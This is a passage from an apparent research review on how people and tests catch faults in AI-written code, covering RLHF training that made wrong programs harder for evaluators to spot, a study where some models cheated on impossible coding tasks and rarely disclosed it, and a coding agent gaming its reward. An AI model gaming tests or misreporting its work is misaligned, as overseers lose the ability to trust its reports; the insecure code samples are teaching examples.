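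Ramler and colleagues gave the students the compiled library and its documentation, but not the source code. The models therefore had to base expected results on the documentation or on Java's standard collections, which the library resembles. That may be why they helped when EvoSuite had not. A test that expects the right result fails on a faulty program without anyone having to correct the test first. EvoSuite's tests pass on the faulty program, so the fault stays hidden until someone notices that the expected value is wrong.

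The comparison is limited because the groups were more than a decade apart and people were not randomly assigned to them. Students in the newer group could also withhold their results, as three did, and weak performers may have been more likely to do so. The false alarms are informative even without the comparison. The instructions asked for a failing test for each defect found, and 27 of the 30 students handed in at least one test that failed on correct code. These students had either mistaken the model's error for a defect in the library or not looked into the failure.

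When a test fails, the developer must decide whether to change the program or the test. Ardic, Le Dilavrec and Zaidman (2025) watched 12 undergraduates make such decisions in *How Students Use Generative AI for Software Testing*. The students tested two existing Java functions with the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-3.5 at the time. Every student who asked for a whole set of tests at once had to correct some of them by hand, mostly by changing the expected values.

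One of the functions returns the first character of each part of a text. For "Customer: Service: Team", split at the colons, ChatGPT expected "CST". The second and third parts begin with a space, so the function returns "C" followed by two spaces. A person who overlooked the spaces might make the same mistake. The failing test exposed it, and the fix was to change the expected value to match the function's behaviour.

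That was the right decision because these functions came from a widely used library and the students had no reason to doubt them. With a newly generated program, the same habit would turn a test that had found a fault into one that records the faulty behaviour as correct, as EvoSuite does. Ardic and colleagues also report that some students felt little ownership of tests they had not written and were more inclined to accept them without careful evaluation. Yet students often complained in the interviews that they did not trust ChatGPT's output, so low trust evidently does not guarantee careful checking.

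More recent assistants make fewer mistakes of this kind, and their users may check even less. In *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?*, Fang, Asoulin-Handelman and colleagues (2026) compared general AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude with TestCompass, a tool that suggests what to test but leaves students to write the tests. Eighteen students tested two small Java programs, one that steers a rover and one that keeps score in bowling. The researchers assigned nine students to each group, but one in the TestCompass group used only a general assistant, so they counted that student in the other group. This left eight students with TestCompass and ten with general assistants.

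| Average per student | TestCompass, rover / bowling | General assistant, rover / bowling |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes writing, revising and inspecting tests | 22.3 / 27.1 | 11.1 / 8.9 |
| Minutes consulting the AI | 2.3 / 2.5 | 13.5 / 12.4 |
| Students who ran the tests or inspected results | 7 of 8 / 7 of 8 | 5 of 10 / 6 of 10 |
| Number of tests | 12.0 / 17.9 | 28.3 / 27.6 |
| Share of planted changes caught | 79% / 81% | 85% / 92% |
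| Erroneous tests | 0.0% / 11.0% | 0.3% / 2.6% |

Four or five of the ten students with a general assistant handed in tests for a program without being seen to run them or look at a result. On average, their group's tests covered more of the code and caught more of the planted changes than the TestCompass group's, but these differences were not statistically significant. Students rated the general assistants more helpful (4.7 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for TestCompass), and their confidence in their own testing hardly changed with either tool.

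The tests contained so few errors that students who skipped the checking lost little. But Fang and colleagues gave the students complete programs without planted faults. An assistant that reads a correct program and copies its behaviour into the tests will produce correct tests, so an error rate of 0.3% or 2.6% is weak evidence of how accurate its tests would be for a faulty program.

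## Human evaluators and models trained to win approval

How easily people find a model's mistakes also depends on how its developers trained it. A common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with people rating a model's answers. Developers then adjust the model to produce more answers like those people rated highly. People are too slow to rate every answer during training, so an automatic scorer that imitates their ratings usually takes their place.

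Evaluators can rate an answer higher because it is better or because its faults are harder to see. Both earn the same reward, so approval can rise while the share of right answers does not change. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using reading-comprehension questions for half of the study and programs for the other half.

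### Training on two simple tests

The programs were attempts to solve problems from APPS, a benchmark of algorithmic puzzles with an average of 34 unit tests each. Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem. They first trained a small open model, Deepseek-Coder-7B, to imitate the benchmark's own solutions.

The next stage required a large set of human verdicts on programs, which did not exist, so the researchers ran a pilot study of how people check such programs. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, with simple inputs. To imitate this, the researchers rewarded programs in training for passing the two simplest APPS tests for their problem, defined as the two that the starting model's programs passed most often. Passing these tests had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between evaluators and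 higher than the 0.49 between actual correctness and the verdicts.

The programming model therefore never received a human rating. Wen and colleagues trained it against a weak test suite that resembled people's own checks, so the experiment is directly relevant to supplied tests.

The following made-up numbers show what such training can do.

| Out of 100 programs | Before training | After training |
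|---|---|---|
| Correct | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong, but pass the two tests | 20 | 35 |
| Fail at least one of the two tests | 45 | 28 |

Training rewards programs that pass equally, whether or not they are correct. On a hard problem, an incorrect program that passes is easier to produce than a correct one. Training raises the share of programs that pass from 55% to 72%, but a pass becomes weaker evidence that a program is correct. Before training, 35 of the 55 passing programs were correct (64%), compared with 37 of 72 afterwards (51%).

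### Ten evaluators with ten minutes per program

Wen and colleagues hired 20 people who knew Python well, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering. Each first judged ten practice programs. The researchers dropped anyone who seemed to be submitting ChatGPT's answers, or who wrote tests in the wrong format and then blamed the program. Ten evaluators remained.

The evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could read it and run it on their own inputs, but received no tests. The web page blocked copying so that they could not paste the code into a chatbot. No evaluator saw the same problem twice or knew which version of the model had written a program.

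Evaluators chose one of five levels of confidence that the program was correct, from 0% to 100%. Anything above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" counted as a rejection. A verdict given with full confidence paid $9 if right and $1 if wrong, one given at the next level down paid $4 or $2, and "unsure" always paid $2. This gave evaluators a good reason to get the verdict right, but it also rewarded overconfidence, since someone who was purely guessing could expect $5 at full confidence and only $2 for "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the confidence levels as probabilities.

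The evaluators judged the programs that each version of the model wrote for 250 problems. After training, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely rose. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later re-examined the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and measured the starting model's correctness at 35%, close to the original figure.

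The share of wrong verdicts rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Rejecting every program without reading it would have been wrong only about 35% of the time.

The approval and error rates rose by almost the same amount, 14.3 and 14.4 points. If correctness stays the same, accepting more wrong programs raises both rates, while accepting more correct ones raises approval but lowers error. Nearly all the additional approvals must therefore have gone to wrong programs.

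False acceptance rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only on problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so that it could not change just because one version failed on problems that were harder to judge. Nine of the ten evaluators made more errors with the trained model (p = 0.049), so one or two careless people do not explain the result.

Less scrutiny does not explain the evaluators' worse results either. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more varied inputs. Many of the people who missed silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment never examined a relevant case, but here people did worse despite trying at least as hard.

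The programs had changed. The starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, whereas the trained model's could pass all three to five. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read and had fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, but they were not always closer to being right. In one pair that Wen and colleagues print, the starting model's program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's passed 32.6%, but the evaluator recognized only the starting model's program as wrong.

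### Why a pass is worth more from some models than others

Tests supplied with code have the same weakness. The share of wrong programs that a suite exposes, *f*, depends on which mistakes the model makes as well as on the suite. Training against similar tests removes the mistakes those tests expose but can leave the others in place. If one model's passing code has nearly always been correct, a team cannot assume the same of the next model, even with the same tests.

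*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) describes how developers now routinely train coding models against test suites and treat a pass as proof of correctness, which makes the thoroughness of those suites important. Wen and colleagues also trained a version of their model on all the APPS tests and had people judge its solutions to 160 of the 250 problems. The model's correctness improved, false acceptance rose much less than after training on two tests, and the evaluators' confidence became better calibrated. The weakness of the two tests seems to have caused the harm, since the same kind of training with better tests mostly avoided it.

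Weak tests don't always have this effect. Zhang trained a small model on 250 short Python tasks, once with the usual three or so tests per task and once with about a hundred others. The weak tests inflated the model's training score by 8.37 points. But on new tasks the two versions differed by only 0.20 points, and the share of rewarded programs that were wrong stayed about the same throughout training. The model already produced the same wrong outputs before training. Two other small models gave similar results.

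Zhang's tasks were easier than the APPS problems, and Zhang's weak test suites were the ones that came with the tasks, whereas the APPS experiment used the two easiest tests for each problem. Either difference might explain why wrong programs did not become more common among those that passed in Zhang's experiment. Zhang used no human evaluators, so the experiment does not show whether the programs became harder for people to judge.

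Current models also differ in what they do when honest work cannot pass the tests. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models coding tasks that a contradictory test made impossible. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts and reported the contradiction in 238 of them. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its 120 attempts. The three models that cheated clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 27% of their cheating attempts. After such a cheat, a report that all tests pass is still literally true, so a reviewer needs to know which model wrote the report. The experiment does not show whether training caused the difference between models.

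### Objections and replies

Chandna and colleagues mainly criticize the reading-comprehension half. During training, the software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions had no clear answer in the remaining text, and the automatic scorer was not given the story. Under those conditions, a model can hardly improve except by sounding convincing. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and changed the prompts, accuracy rose above 70%. They repeated only one of the two reading-comprehension set-ups and did not use human evaluators.

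The programming half had a milder version of the problem. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word). A tight limit may favour dense code, which is harder to check. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, but they say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The version trained on all the tests supports their view, because it probably had the same limits, yet its correctness improved without a similar jump in false acceptance.

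In a reply printed with the critique, Wen and colleagues say that common training software cuts text this way and that they built the flaws into the scorers to imitate people with too little time. They add that they never prompted the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper calls its method standard and does not mention the cuts.

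It makes little difference to someone reviewing the code whether the result counts as unintended, but it matters more whether the training was realistic. Few developers would deliberately choose the two easiest tests, so the experiment is good evidence that training on weak checks can make wrong programs harder to catch, but not that ordinary training does so by 18 points.

The model was also weak by today's standards, solving only about a third of the problems. A better model writes fewer wrong programs, though the remaining ones may be harder to spot. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the evaluators' ability. The evaluators used more than nine of their ten minutes on average, so more time might have helped them.

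### Other judges and later feedback

No one seems to have repeated the programming experiment with people. The closest later study of expert reviewers is METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source Python projects to review 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed a benchmark's tests. The maintainers knew about the passing test results but not whether a person or an AI had written each change.

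The expert reviewers would have turned down about half of the passing changes, even after METR adjusted for their strictness. They also turned down 32% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had accepted. Experts clearly do not accept everything just because they are told that the tests passed. They rejected some changes for style and others because the code did not work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more changes accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests and still failed at their main purpose. The models differ in too many ways to attribute this to training on tests.

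AI judges cannot easily replace people. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), three of them accepted 45%, 60% and 26% of a set of wrong programs. All three accepted the same 16%, more than twice the share expected if their errors were independent. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), AI judges chose between a right and a wrong APPS solution. Without running the code, they chose the right one only 26% to 42% of the time. Running it raised one judge's score from 31% to 71%. But Wen and colleagues' human evaluators could run the code too, and a few runs help less once training has removed the errors those runs would reveal.

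Another remedy is to collect ratings later, when people know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this on a shopping chatbot with 200 participants. They trained one version on ratings a language model gave right after the conversation and another on ratings it gave after a simulated purchase. Participants were about equally satisfied with the two at first (3.74 and 3.69 out of 5). After learning whether the product met their needs, they rated the first version 2.65 and the second 3.71. Buyers regretted 64% of their purchases with the first and 23% with the second.

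At least one company already trains a coding agent on its users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its agent Composer as often as every five hours. In a comparison with the previous version, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Neither figure measures correctness, because a defect that the user doesn't notice also stays in the code and draws no complaint.

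Cursor's team found two cases where training raised the reward without improving the work. In one, Composer issued broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the team had been discarding examples with broken commands instead of penalising them. In the other, it put off risky edits by asking questions. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that each exploit works like a bug report. Their argument is reasonable for failures that users notice, but Composer's feedback usually arrives within an hour of an edit, and a silent defect can take much longer to cause trouble.

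## Insecure code written with assistants, and what tests can say about it

A security flaw is often a silent defect, because an insecure program can work as its users expect until an attacker sends an input that they never would. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 47 people, 85% of them students, had up to two hours for short programming tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Of these, 33 were randomly assigned an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex, an early code model, and the other 14 worked without one. All participants knew that the tasks concerned security and could run code and search the web, but none received tests.

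### Results task by task

The researchers dropped one task because its wording was too vague. The table gives their verdicts on the other five.

| Task | Secure, with / without assistant | Insecure, with / without assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a string (Python) | 21% / 43% | 52% / 14% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% / 21% | 0% / 0% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% / 29% | 73% / 50% |
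| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% / 50% | 36% / 21% |
| Turn a number into text with commas (C) | 21% / 14% | 33% / 43% |

The programs missing from both columns had lesser mistakes, or the researchers could not rate them, often because the code did not run. On the signing task, for example, most programs in both groups used a poor source of randomness. On the encryption task, people with the assistant more often used ciphers that are trivial to break, such as one that swaps each letter for another.

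The folder task asked for a function that opens files in "/safedir" and nowhere else. The assistant often suggested something like this:

```python
def open_safe(path):
    if path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return open(path)
```

The function opens "/safedir/notes.txt" and refuses "/etc/passwd". But ".." in a path means the folder above, so "/safedir/../etc/passwd" starts with "/safedir" and still leads outside that folder. A secure version works out the full path before checking it. Most people who got this right already knew it or found it through a web search, and people with an assistant may have been less likely to search.

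Perry and colleagues' evidence is a little weaker than their summary, which says that people with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code. Controlling for experience and security training in a regression over all five tasks, they estimated that the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, but this was not quite significant at the 5% level (p = 0.056). In separate regressions for each task, the effect was strongest for encryption (p = 0.018), but even that was not significant after they corrected for testing five tasks.

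The result for the database task is also uncertain. Programs for this task are open to SQL injection if they paste a student's name straight into a database command, because someone can enter a "name" that contains a command of its own. The paper's text gives the share of people without the assistant who wrote such a program as 7% (one person), but its table gives 21% (three people). The reported p-value of 0.041 fits one person, and it would be about 0.3 with three.

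### Belief, trust and prompts

On all five tasks, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. On the encryption task, people who wrote insecure answers rated them 3.5 out of 5 for security if they had the assistant and 2.0 if they did not, though very few people without the assistant wrote insecure answers.

People who trusted the assistant less tended to write more secure code with it. On the folder task, those with secure answers rated their trust in it at 1.5 on average, compared with 4.0 for those with insecure answers. The gap was wider on the signing task, 1.0 compared with 3.53, but only one person with the assistant solved that task securely. Distrust may have led people to check more, or those who knew more about security may have been both warier and more competent.

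Perry and colleagues also compared each answer with the closest text the assistant had produced, and found that 87% of the secure answers needed substantial edits. People did better when they gave the assistant a function header to complete or asked it for small helper functions, and worse when they reused its last output as the next prompt, which could repeat a mistake. Only 1% of prompts mentioned security.

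### Experiments that found little or no harm

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) gave 58 students two weeks to complete 11 functions for a shopping list in C. Half had an assistant that ran a smaller Codex model. C leaves memory management to the programmer, so a program can write past the space reserved for a piece of text, which an attacker may be able to exploit. Three of the researchers read the code together without knowing who had used the assistant. They counted weaknesses of known types and called a weakness severe if its type was on a list of the 25 most dangerous.

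The study's main result is that students with the assistant produced severe weaknesses at a rate no more than 10% higher than students without it. The researchers chose 10% as the largest increase they would tolerate, then tested whether they could rule out anything larger. Per line of code, they could for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly could not for functions that also passed the tests (p = 0.06). In both cases, the assisted students had fewer severe weaknesses per line.

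The comparison changes when severe weaknesses are counted per function or in total instead of per line. Assisted students wrote longer programs, and their compiling functions averaged 2.21 severe weaknesses, against 2.09 in the other group. They also finished more functions, so their code had 451 severe weaknesses in total, compared with 290. Whether the higher total counts as harm depends on what would have happened to the functions the unassisted students didn't finish. If those students had eventually written them, they would presumably have added flaws too.

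In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Asokan and Nagappan, 2023), 25 participants, all but two of them students, had to solve two C problems, one with Copilot and one without, in up to an hour each. The researchers listed 11 or 12 possible weaknesses for each problem and scored each program by the percentage it avoided. On the easier problem, a sign-in function, the median score was 81.8 with or without Copilot. On the harder one, which carries out the transactions listed in a file, it was 54.2 with Copilot and 41.7 without. The apparent benefit on the harder problem comes from comparing groups of 10 and 8 programs, and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36).

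The choice of task probably explains much of the disagreement with Perry and colleagues. In each of their Python and JavaScript tasks, security depends on one or two decisions, such as which cipher or library to use, and accepting a single suggestion can settle them. The flaws in C are mostly small omissions, like a missing check for a null pointer, which students make with or without an assistant. Perry and colleagues' C task also showed no clear harm from using one.

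Differences between the participants do not explain much of the difference in results, since the large majority in all three experiments were students. The experiments differed more in how they measured security. Perry and colleagues judged each answer as a whole, including answers that did not work, while Asare and colleagues scored only programs that passed a basic test. The shopping-list study counted security flaws per line, a rate that can fall simply because an assistant writes longer code. Chance could also account for part of the difference, because all three experiments were small.

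A larger and newer experiment also found no clear effect. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers, mostly freelancers, build a small web application with user accounts. Each developer used the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version, or no AI. Security did not differ significantly between the three groups, though more experienced programmers wrote more secure code. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but it could have missed a small one.

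Records of real work are less reassuring. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of developers' sessions with coding agents, reports that "vibe-coded" changes introduced vulnerabilities flagged by an automatic scanner at about 3.8 times the rate of changes written by people alone. But developers chose which work to hand over, so the agents may have had riskier code to write or less careful supervisors.

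### Working programs with insecure connections

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) studied 44 professional freelance developers. Each did one Java task with Copilot, which then ran GPT-4o, and another without it. One task was to open a secure connection to a server. The other was to let a desktop program read the number of unread messages in a Gmail account, with the user's permission. The researchers told all the developers that their code would be evaluated for both correctness and security.

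Everyone got the connection working, taking 14 minutes on average with Copilot and 26 without. On the harder Gmail task, 20 of 22 people with Copilot produced a working program, compared with 10 of 22 without it (p = 0.007).

None of the programs was fully secure. On the connection task, 18 of 22 people with Copilot and 19 of 22 without it used an outdated version of the security protocol or did not specify one. Nobody checked that the server's certificate carried the right name. On the Gmail task, every program analysed lacked several protections against login hijacking. Because everyone failed the overall standard, Copilot's effect could be judged only from individual mistakes, and their frequencies differed between the groups by no more than a few people.

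Seven participants mentioned security in their prompts, but five had copied the wording from the task description. One of the other two told Copilot to act as a security expert. Copilot first wrote code that accepted any certificate, with a note that the developer should replace that part before real use. The participant asked it to double-check the security, and it fixed the problem.

Few participants recognised that their code was insecure. In 88 self-assessments, only 11 people disagreed that they had solved the task securely, three of them after using Copilot. But Copilot does not seem to have made people more confident overall. The percentages that Mousavi and colleagues report work out to 31 of 44 people agreeing that their solution was secure with Copilot, and the same number without it. Agreement was higher with Copilot on the Gmail task and lower on the connection task. Many people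 without Copilot had no working Gmail program, which gave them good reason to doubt that they had solved the task securely.

After the experiment, the researchers reopened 38 of the Copilot sessions and asked Copilot to improve the code to follow good security practice. It corrected the protocol version in 13 of 14 cases and added the missing name check in 42%. On the Gmail task, it gave sensible advice about storing passwords and keys but never mentioned the missing login protections. A developer reading the reply to such a vague request would have had no easy way to tell which flaws had been fixed and which remained.

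### Why a test accepts a program that trusts everyone

Secure connections rely on TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic. The server proves its identity with a certificate, a file that links its name to its cryptographic key and bears the signature of an authority. The program that connects should check that it trusts the authority and that the name is the one it wanted. In Java, a component called a trust manager makes the first check. One of its methods must raise an error if the certificate is unacceptable, so an empty method accepts everything:

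```java
public void checkServerTrusted(X509Certificate[] chain, String authType) {
}
```

The connection is still encrypted, but it may be to the wrong party. An attacker on the same network can impersonate the server with a homemade certificate, read the traffic and forward it to the real server without either side detecting it. Three participants made this mistake, one of them with Copilot.

An ordinary test of the connection would resemble the first of these two:

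```java
@Test
void connects() throws Exception {
    createSSLSocket("shop.example", 443).startHandshake();
}

@Test
void refusesUnknownCertificate() throws Exception {
    SSLSocket s = createSSLSocket("impostor.example", 443);
    assertThrows(SSLException.class, s::startHandshake);
}
```

Calling `startHandshake` makes the program check the server's certificate and raise an error if the check fails. The first test uses the real server, whose certificate is good, so a program passes whether or not it checks. The second test needs a server set up with a certificate from an unknown authority, and it passes only if the connection fails. A program that skips the check connects anyway and fails this test.

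Insecure code can pass a functional test that secure code fails. If a team's test server uses a self-signed certificate, secure code rejects the certificate and fails the first test, while code with an empty certificate-checking method accepts any certificate and passes. Mousavi and colleagues prevented this by adding their server's certificate to the trusted list on every participant's machine, which may be why so few participants replaced the built-in check.

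The second test would not catch the missing name check, though. An attacker can get a genuine certificate for their own website and present it, and a program that never compares names will accept it. Only a test with a trusted certificate for the wrong server would reveal the flaw, and all 44 connection programs would have failed it.

### Security left until the review

If people seldom ask for security, they have to notice later that it is missing. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then watched 14 of them code with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They conclude that assistants lead people to think about security when reviewing code rather than when writing it, and that security then competes with time pressure.

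All 14 developers left security out of their first prompt, according to most of the paper, although one passage puts the number at 12. They had all just discussed security in an interview. The tasks didn't mention security either, and only two people noticed flaws that nobody had pointed out. One task was to write a service that updates a user's profile. The generated code took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit another person's profile by sending that person's identifier. One developer saw this at once. Another, on a different task, asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and it raised a type of attack the developer had not considered. Neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI seemed to predict who would notice.

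A test that updates the sender's own profile would pass on the faulty service. One developer in the study called testing "the main thing for AI stuff" and said manual tests were far better than the AI's. Reviewers who look for security problems mainly by testing may miss them if the tests don't include anything an attacker would do.

There was no group without an assistant, so the evidence for a shift comes from the developers' own accounts. People also left out security before they had assistants. In the experiment reported in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), participants saved passwords as plain text when the researchers did not explicitly ask for secure storage. But someone who writes password storage by hand at least has to decide how to do it, while someone who accepts a finished version may not realize there was a decision to make.

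### The argument from insecure code to tests

Together, these studies suggest that a passing test suite may make people more confident in a program without showing whether it is secure, although none of the studies was designed to examine tests. People overrate the security of code they write with an assistant, and functional tests check whether a program does what its users want but seldom cover what an attacker would try.

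| Study | Tests available to participants | Did it ask how secure people thought their code was? |
|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | None supplied; some wrote their own | Yes |
| Sandoval and colleagues | A basic test for each function | Not reported |
| Asare and colleagues | One basic test per problem, optional | Yes |
| Mousavi and colleagues | None reported; they could run the program | Yes |
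| Bappy and colleagues | None reported; they could run the code | No, but it asked how far they trusted AI |

Several studies measured the overconfidence, but they disagree on whether assistants cause it. Perry and colleagues found more overconfidence among people with an assistant, while Mousavi and colleagues found about the same amount with and without one. People who used Copilot on the harder problem in Asare and colleagues' study were more confident in their code's security, but their code also scored somewhat higher. The participants in all these studies were judging programs they had helped to write. Someone who reviews an agent's finished work may be more suspicious, or may know too little about the code to have doubts.

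The studies' own tables support the claim that functional tests reveal little about security. Perry and colleagues judged that 77 of the 165 programs written with the assistant worked correctly. A perfect functional test suite would have passed exactly those 77, of which 18 (23%) were secure. Among the 57 programs that did not fully work but whose security the researchers could rate, 13 were secure, also 23%. Over the five tasks together, knowing that an assisted program worked would not have helped a reviewer predict whether it was secure.

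Programs written without the assistant were more often secure if they worked. Of the 37 that worked, 19 were secure (51%), compared with 3 of the 21 others (14%). Only 14 people wrote these programs, and the totals combine five very different tasks, so part of the difference may be chance. But there is also a plausible reason for it. Someone who gets encryption to work unaided has probably had to read about it and picked up some security advice on the way. An assistant supplies working code without the reading, so passing a test is no longer a sign that the developer took some care.

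In the shopping-list study, students could run their tests as often as they liked. Functions that passed averaged 2.20 severe weaknesses, and functions that compiled but failed averaged 2.10. One passing function wrote a description of an item, such as its name and price, into a block of memory with room for about 100 characters. It never checked the length, so a long enough name would overwrite whatever came next in memory. Sandoval and colleagues rank this among the most dangerous kinds of weakness, but a test with ordinary item names will not trigger it.

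Every program that Asare and colleagues analysed had passed the basic test, but those for the harder problem had an average of 5.6 of the 12 listed weaknesses. The researchers also ran a tougher test with unusual inputs, which participants had not seen. On the harder problem, programs that passed it had a mean security score of 57, compared with 49 for those that passed only the basic test. On the easier problem, the scores were 79 and 80 respectively. Tougher functional tests may catch slightly more security flaws, since some of these flaws also make programs fail on unusual inputs, but these groups are far too small to establish this.

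The same gap exists when agents work alone. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of real feature requests on which an agent running Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code for 57% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%. In the paper's own tests of a newer open model on short Python tasks, about a fifth of the working programs failed a security test.

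The last step in the argument, that passing tests makes people more confident in the code's security, is an inference. Neither these studies nor Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment gave tests to some people and withheld them from others, so they can't show how a pass affected anyone's confidence. The inference is consistent with a single case in Perry and colleagues' study, in which a participant accepted an insecure signing function after it passed tests the participant had written. It is also consistent with Dissanayake and colleagues' finding that confidence hardly differed between found and missed defects.

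Some evidence weighs against the assumption that people's confidence in a program's correctness carries over to its security. After solving Asare and colleagues' problems, people gave their program's correctness one of the top two ratings 82% of the time, but its security only 58% of the time. Many were still too optimistic about security, but their confidence evidently carried over only in part.

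Even if passing tests make reviewers look less carefully, they may cause few additional flaws to be missed, since only 2 of 14 developers noticed unstated flaws in Bappy and colleagues' sessions. The harm could be greater for specialists, who would otherwise catch many more flaws, or for a team that skips a planned security review because all the tests passed.

### Supplying security tests as well

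A test suite can also include attacks. The second certificate test is only a few lines long, although someone has to set up the fake server. Guo and colleagues provide good evidence that such tests help once someone has written them. They took 14 tasks on which three coding agents had all written working but insecure code, and showed each agent the security tests its code had failed, without naming the vulnerability. The agents fixed 36 of the 42 programs (86%) without breaking what worked.

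In a new session, the agents introduced the same type of vulnerability almost as often as agents that had never seen the earlier failure (26.7% of the time, compared with 27.5%). A team can't assume that an agent that has fixed one SQL injection will avoid the next, so it needs a security test for each new piece of code.

Writing a security test also requires someone to think of the attack. Developers who do not mention security when they ask for code may not mention it when they ask for tests, and a general request for security may not be enough. Guo and colleagues added security advice to the agents' instructions. A one-line reminder lowered the rate of vulnerable programs from 27.5% to 25.3%, which could be chance. Advice written for the general type of code lowered it to 16.7%, and advice that stated what the particular program had to check lowered it to 6.9%. The experiment concerned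 writing code, but tests probably have the same problem, because a useful security test also has to check for a specific failure.

Security tests also need to be paired with functional tests. A program that refuses every connection passes `refusesUnknownCertificate`, and a function that never opens a file passes any test that checks whether it opens forbidden files. For this reason, Guo and colleagues counted a repair only if the program passed both kinds of test.

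No human reviewers took part in that study, so it shows that security tests can raise the share of flaws a suite exposes, but not how people react when such tests pass. A reviewer may reasonably relax more after a security test passes than after a functional one does, but the code can still be unsafe. In the folder task, for example, a suite might check that the function refuses to open "/etc/passwd". The version that only compares the start of the path passes this test but still opens "/safedir/../etc/passwd".

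## How working developers use an agent's test results

Experiments fix the task, the tests and the time limit, but working developers decide for themselves how much to trust a passing test. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Most used agents daily, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years.

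Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The researchers had not planned this. Confidentiality agreements made developers at other companies reluctant to take part. Fifteen participants used Copilot, an assistant from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. The interviews also covered competing agents, and participants complained openly about agents' mistakes.

Participants described four kinds of oversight. Before handing over a task, they set limits, such as listing things the agent must never delete. They planned the work with the agent, often splitting it into pieces small enough to test separately. They rarely watched the agent work, partly because it finished most tasks for production software in about a minute or less. Above all, they reviewed the finished work.

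That review is hard, which makes tests attractive. Participants found an agent's code slower to read than their own, and there was a lot of it. When they asked for a correction, the agent might also change other parts of the code, so they had to review everything again. Rerunning the tests takes almost no effort, and a test that used to pass but now fails can show that a correction broke something.

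### Four shortcuts

Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts developers take when they review finished work. One is to judge the work by the agent's plan. A participant said he looked at the plan and did not care what the agent did in between. This shortcut works only if the agent follows its plan. When writing the billing function from Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, for example, an agent could plan to subtract refunds but write code that ignores them.

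Participants also relied on passing tests instead of reading the code. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe this as treating the tests as a guarantee of correctness.

Skimming was also common. One participant looked over the name and inputs of each new function and, if one seemed out of place, asked the agent whether it was necessary. Another had the agent diagram how data moves through a large change, to check that the main parts were there and properly connected.

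When participants didn't know enough to judge the code, they tended to trust the agent. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the code is right, but Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistakes even though they worked separately.

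These shortcuts can all fail at once. Suppose an agent assumes the median is the middle element of any sorted list. It plans to sort the list and pick that element, writes code that does so, tests the code on lists of odd length and summarises its work accurately. A developer who checks the plan, the test result and the summary will find that they agree, but all three come from the same misunderstanding.

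### Tests in place of reading

One participant had the agent run the tests they had agreed on and show him the results, because he could spot a bad result more easily than a fault in the code. Developers used failed tests to decide where to look. Passing tests gave them confidence that the agent had done its job, and could be enough for them to end the review.

"Guarantee" is the researchers' word, and it may overstate what participants believed. The paper gives no count of how many participants relied on tests this way. The participant who preferred test results to code also described going through an agent's changes file by file, so he may have used the tests partly to decide when the code was worth reading.

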